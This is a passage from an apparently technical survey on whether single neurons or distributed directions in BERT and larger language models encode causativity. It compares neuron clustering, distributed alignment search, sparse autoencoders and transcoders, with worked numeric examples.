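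To find groups, the team represented each neuron by the average word vector of its top sentences, sorted the neurons into twelve clusters, and checked whether the clusters matched BERT's twelve layers. Cluster and layer matched for 15.9% of neurons, compared with 9.6% in a model with random weights, so neurons in the same layer have only slightly similar top sentences. Groups that cut across layers may be more coherent, but this test doesn't measure that.

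For causativity, researchers could calculate the share of causative sentences among each neuron's 10,000 strongest inputs and check whether any cluster stands out. This might turn up something nobody thought to look for, such as a neuron for verbs of breaking. But it would miss neurons A and B, whose strongest inputs are long sentences, both causative and non-causative. Clustering would put the two neurons together, and the researchers would probably label them "long sentences".

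Looking only at strong inputs also ignores the lower end of a neuron's range. In many modern models, and in BERT, a neuron still produces a small output when its input is negative. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) picked the 1% of neurons in each layer whose input distributions were furthest from a bell curve, and set only their negative inputs to zero. This sharply lowered accuracy on grammar tests in three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

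For comparison, they did the same to enough ordinary units to make the model equally bad at predicting text overall, which took 40% of the units in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Grammar remained largely intact, but errors on eight tests of reasoning and comprehension rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the special 1%. So a small set of units can be important for grammar through activity that a list of their strongest inputs would not show. Anyone who searches BERT's neurons for causativity should therefore also collect the sentences with the lowest values.

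### Directions tested by intervention

If causativity lies along a direction, researchers can look for the direction itself. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used a method called distributed alignment search. It takes the vector b from one sentence (the base) and the vector s from another (the source), and changes b only along a direction a:

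new b = b + (s · a − b · a) a

The direction has length 1, and the dot products measure how far each vector extends along it. In the example, a is (1, −1)/√2. If the base is the medium noncausative sentence, (4, 5), and the source is the long causative one, (8, 7), the formula gives (5, 4), the vector of the medium causative sentence. Copying neuron A alone would give (8, 5). The difference between the two values would then be 3, which no sentence in the table has. The sum would also change, so the intervention would alter sentence length as well as causativity.

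Boguraev and colleagues studied sentences like "I know who the man liked", where "who" is the object of "liked" but comes before it. In "I know that the man liked him", the object is in its usual place. After "liked", a model should expect a full stop in the first sentence and a word like "him" in the second. The team kept the model fixed and trained a direction in its activations. They chose the direction so that copying the value along it from one sentence (the source) into the other made the model predict the continuation that suited the source. They did this for seven constructions with a missing object, at each layer and at several positions in the sentence, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters.

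In the important test, a direction learned from six constructions generally worked on the seventh, and far better than on two control tasks. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other used transitive and intransitive verbs, as in "the man liked him" and "the man ran", and had the same two continuations as the main task, so a direction that merely promoted full stops would have done well on it.

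The transfer was weaker when the missing object changed from a person to a thing, although that makes no difference to the grammar. Directions learned from one-clause sentences also worked poorly around the first verb of two-clause sentences. The model seems to share something between these constructions that is less abstract than a linguist's rule.

This design would suit causativity well. Researchers could learn a direction from verbs of emotion, using "made" and "saw" as the continuations, and test it on verbs of breaking and motion. The direction might simply promote "made", so they would need a version of the second control. The test with "broken" and "fine" could serve as one.

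The result would also help show whether a single neuron encodes the property, because the vector a can line up with one neuron. If one entry of a is close to 1 or −1 and the rest are close to 0, the property belongs to that neuron's coordinate. If a is spread evenly over BERT's 768 coordinates, each entry has an absolute value of only about 0.04.

Causativity may also be a matter of degree. The verb-bias study by Zhou, with Thomas McCoy and Robert Frank, used a method designed for graded properties. It covered 22 verbs like "give", which appear in both "gave her a book" and "gave a book to her". The team collected 2,200 vectors from Llama-2-13B at the verb, found the 50 main directions along which they varied, and fitted a regression that predicted each verb's bias toward one of the two forms from those directions. They then made the smallest change to each vector that gave it a chosen bias,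 and added the vector to the model's activations in a new sentence.

Without editing, verbs with a stronger bias towards "gave a book to her" pushed the model more strongly towards that pattern in the new sentence. When the team reversed each verb's bias (from 0.8 to 0.2, for example), the relationship reversed. When they gave all the verbs the same bias, the differences between verbs disappeared. None of these edits relied on a particular neuron. The main weakness is that the 2,200 vectors come from only 22 verbs, so there are only 22 different values to fit. The team reduced the vectors to 50 directions partly to avoid overfitting.

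Alternating verbs have a similar bias, since some are causative more often than others. A search for causativity could easily pick up how often a verb is causative rather than whether it is causative in a given sentence. In a comparable case, Zhou's team found that editing a verb's bias had an effect as early as layer 5, but the vectors reliably reflected the pattern of their source sentences only from layer 15 onward. If causativity is similar, researchers should fit one direction to each verb's usual behaviour and another to its individual uses, and compare the two.

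### Features learned by sparse autoencoders

Distributed alignment search and regression both require researchers to choose the property first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large set of directions, called features, from unlabelled activations. It approximates each activation vector as

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

where b is a constant vector, each v is a direction and each f is how active that feature is. There can be many more features than coordinates, but only a few may be active at once. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, gives a version that enforces this with an L1 penalty, here on the features' activity and not on a probe's weights:

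loss = (squared error of the approximation) + λ Σ|f|

Researchers hope that each SAE feature stands for one concept, even where the neurons mix several. An SAE trained on neurons A and B might learn one feature for length and others for causativity. But the loss has no term for causativity. In the table, length accounts for 96% of the variance and causativity for 4%, so an SAE could ignore causativity and still approximate the activations well.

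Several recent papers test such features on linguistic properties. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) is the closest to the [CLS] setting because it trained SAEs on vectors for whole sentences. It compared the features with known concepts such as "the subject is *actor*" and measured how often a feature was more active when its concept was present. Ordinary SAEs scored lower than ones trained with concept labels, as expected. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes a study of features at six levels of language, from phonetics to pragmatics. That study used minimal pairs to check whether a feature tracks a property, and interventions to check whether the feature controls it. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a feature's meaning largely by how it changes the model's probability of producing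 a singular or plural verb.

All three designs would work for causativity, but the result might depend on the SAE's size. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), larger SAEs may learn narrower concepts that combine others, as well as concepts that smaller ones lack. A small SAE might have one feature for causative verbs, while a large one might have separate features for frightening, breaking and moving things. Neither result would establish whether the model has a general notion of causativity.

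*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also compared SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly using Gemma-2-9B. For each task, the researchers trained a linear probe on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the classes, the same score that Probeless uses for neurons. They then tested whether adding this SAE probe to five standard kinds of probe improved results, choosing the probe that did best on the validation data for each task. The SAE probe was the best choice for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it as an option slightly lowered average performance on the test data.

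The team also tested SAE probes in the conditions where SAEs seemed most likely to help. The probes brought no gain on average when training examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, they often did worse than a standard probe. The causativity data present much the same difficulties, with rare noncausative uses, labelling errors and unseen verbs.

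SAE features have the advantage that researchers can often describe them. In one task, a probe had to detect the phrase "living room" and was tested in another language. Its eight chosen features included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the probe slightly. Researchers might similarly find that a causativity probe built on SAE features depends on a feature for direct objects.

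However, these results don't favour single neurons. The standard probes used whole activation vectors, so they were free to find any direction.

### The case for plain neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tests hidden units against transcoder features more directly. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the same classification tasks with features from eight transcoders and with hidden units, keeping only the most active hidden units for each token. The hidden units did at least as well in every model.

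They also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single hidden units, with nearly the same input and output weights. Across 13 transcoders, these copies typically made up around half of all feature activity in the later layers. They were the features most likely to reappear when the team retrained a transcoder from a different random start. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the second run, and 7,600 of those were copies of hidden units. In one with a million features, 22,000 had a close match and 10,500 of those were copies, so the pattern is weaker in large transcoders.

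The same paper has some of the best evidence against using single neurons as the unit of analysis. Hidden units were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but clearly harder to interpret over their full range. Each unit's activity also fell into several unrelated groups.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's test with 1,500 two-word phrases is especially relevant to causativity. Probes based on hidden units gave a text containing the phrase a higher score than one without it 98.8% of the time on average. But in the text that activated each chosen unit most, the unit was active on the phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features. A neuron can thus be an excellent input for a probe without representing the property in any ordinary sense. All the published evidence on the causativity neurons comes from how well probes perform with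 them.

Arora and colleagues found a single neuron with a clear effect. They asked Llama 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the neuron's activation by numbers between 0 and 2. For most of the questions, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron seems to promote capitals as answers, much as a neuron in a test of causativity might promote "made". It was one of 257 neurons that the method found for the Dallas question alone. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that such sets are still too large for people to interpret easily.

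### What "a neuron carries causativity" could still mean

If causativity is distributed, the phrase could mean that a neuron contributes to the direction, but this is a very weak claim, since almost every coordinate has some weight in almost any direction. A neuron's share of the direction is more informative. The direction a has length 1, so its squared entries add up to 1 and can serve as the neurons' shares. A and B have 50% each. In a direction spread evenly over 768 coordinates, each has 0.13%. If ten neurons had 90% between them, it would be reasonable to call them causativity neurons as a group, provided that intervening on those ten had nearly the same effect as intervening on the whole direction.

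A neuron might also be reliable over only part of its range. For example, a hidden unit might reach its highest activations only for causative sentences, while its middle values depend on other things. High activation would then be good evidence that a sentence is causative, but low activation would be weak evidence either way, and other neurons would be needed to classify the remaining sentences.

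A stronger meaning is possible too, because a property can be distributed over a layer's output and still depend on one hidden unit. A unit's output weights v usually reach every coordinate, so a unit that detected causativity would change all 768 of them a little. Researchers who examined the coordinates one by one would find no causativity neuron, although the block before them contained one. To look for such a unit, they could measure how far it moves the layer's output along the causativity direction:

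movement = (change in h between the two sentences) × (v · a)

Suppose that the unit's activation h rises by 2 from "The window broke" to "Kim broke the window", and that v · a is 0.3. The unit then moves the output by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 along the direction. If the two sentences are 1.2 apart along that direction, the unit accounts for half of the difference. The test with "made" and "saw" would then show whether the model uses it.
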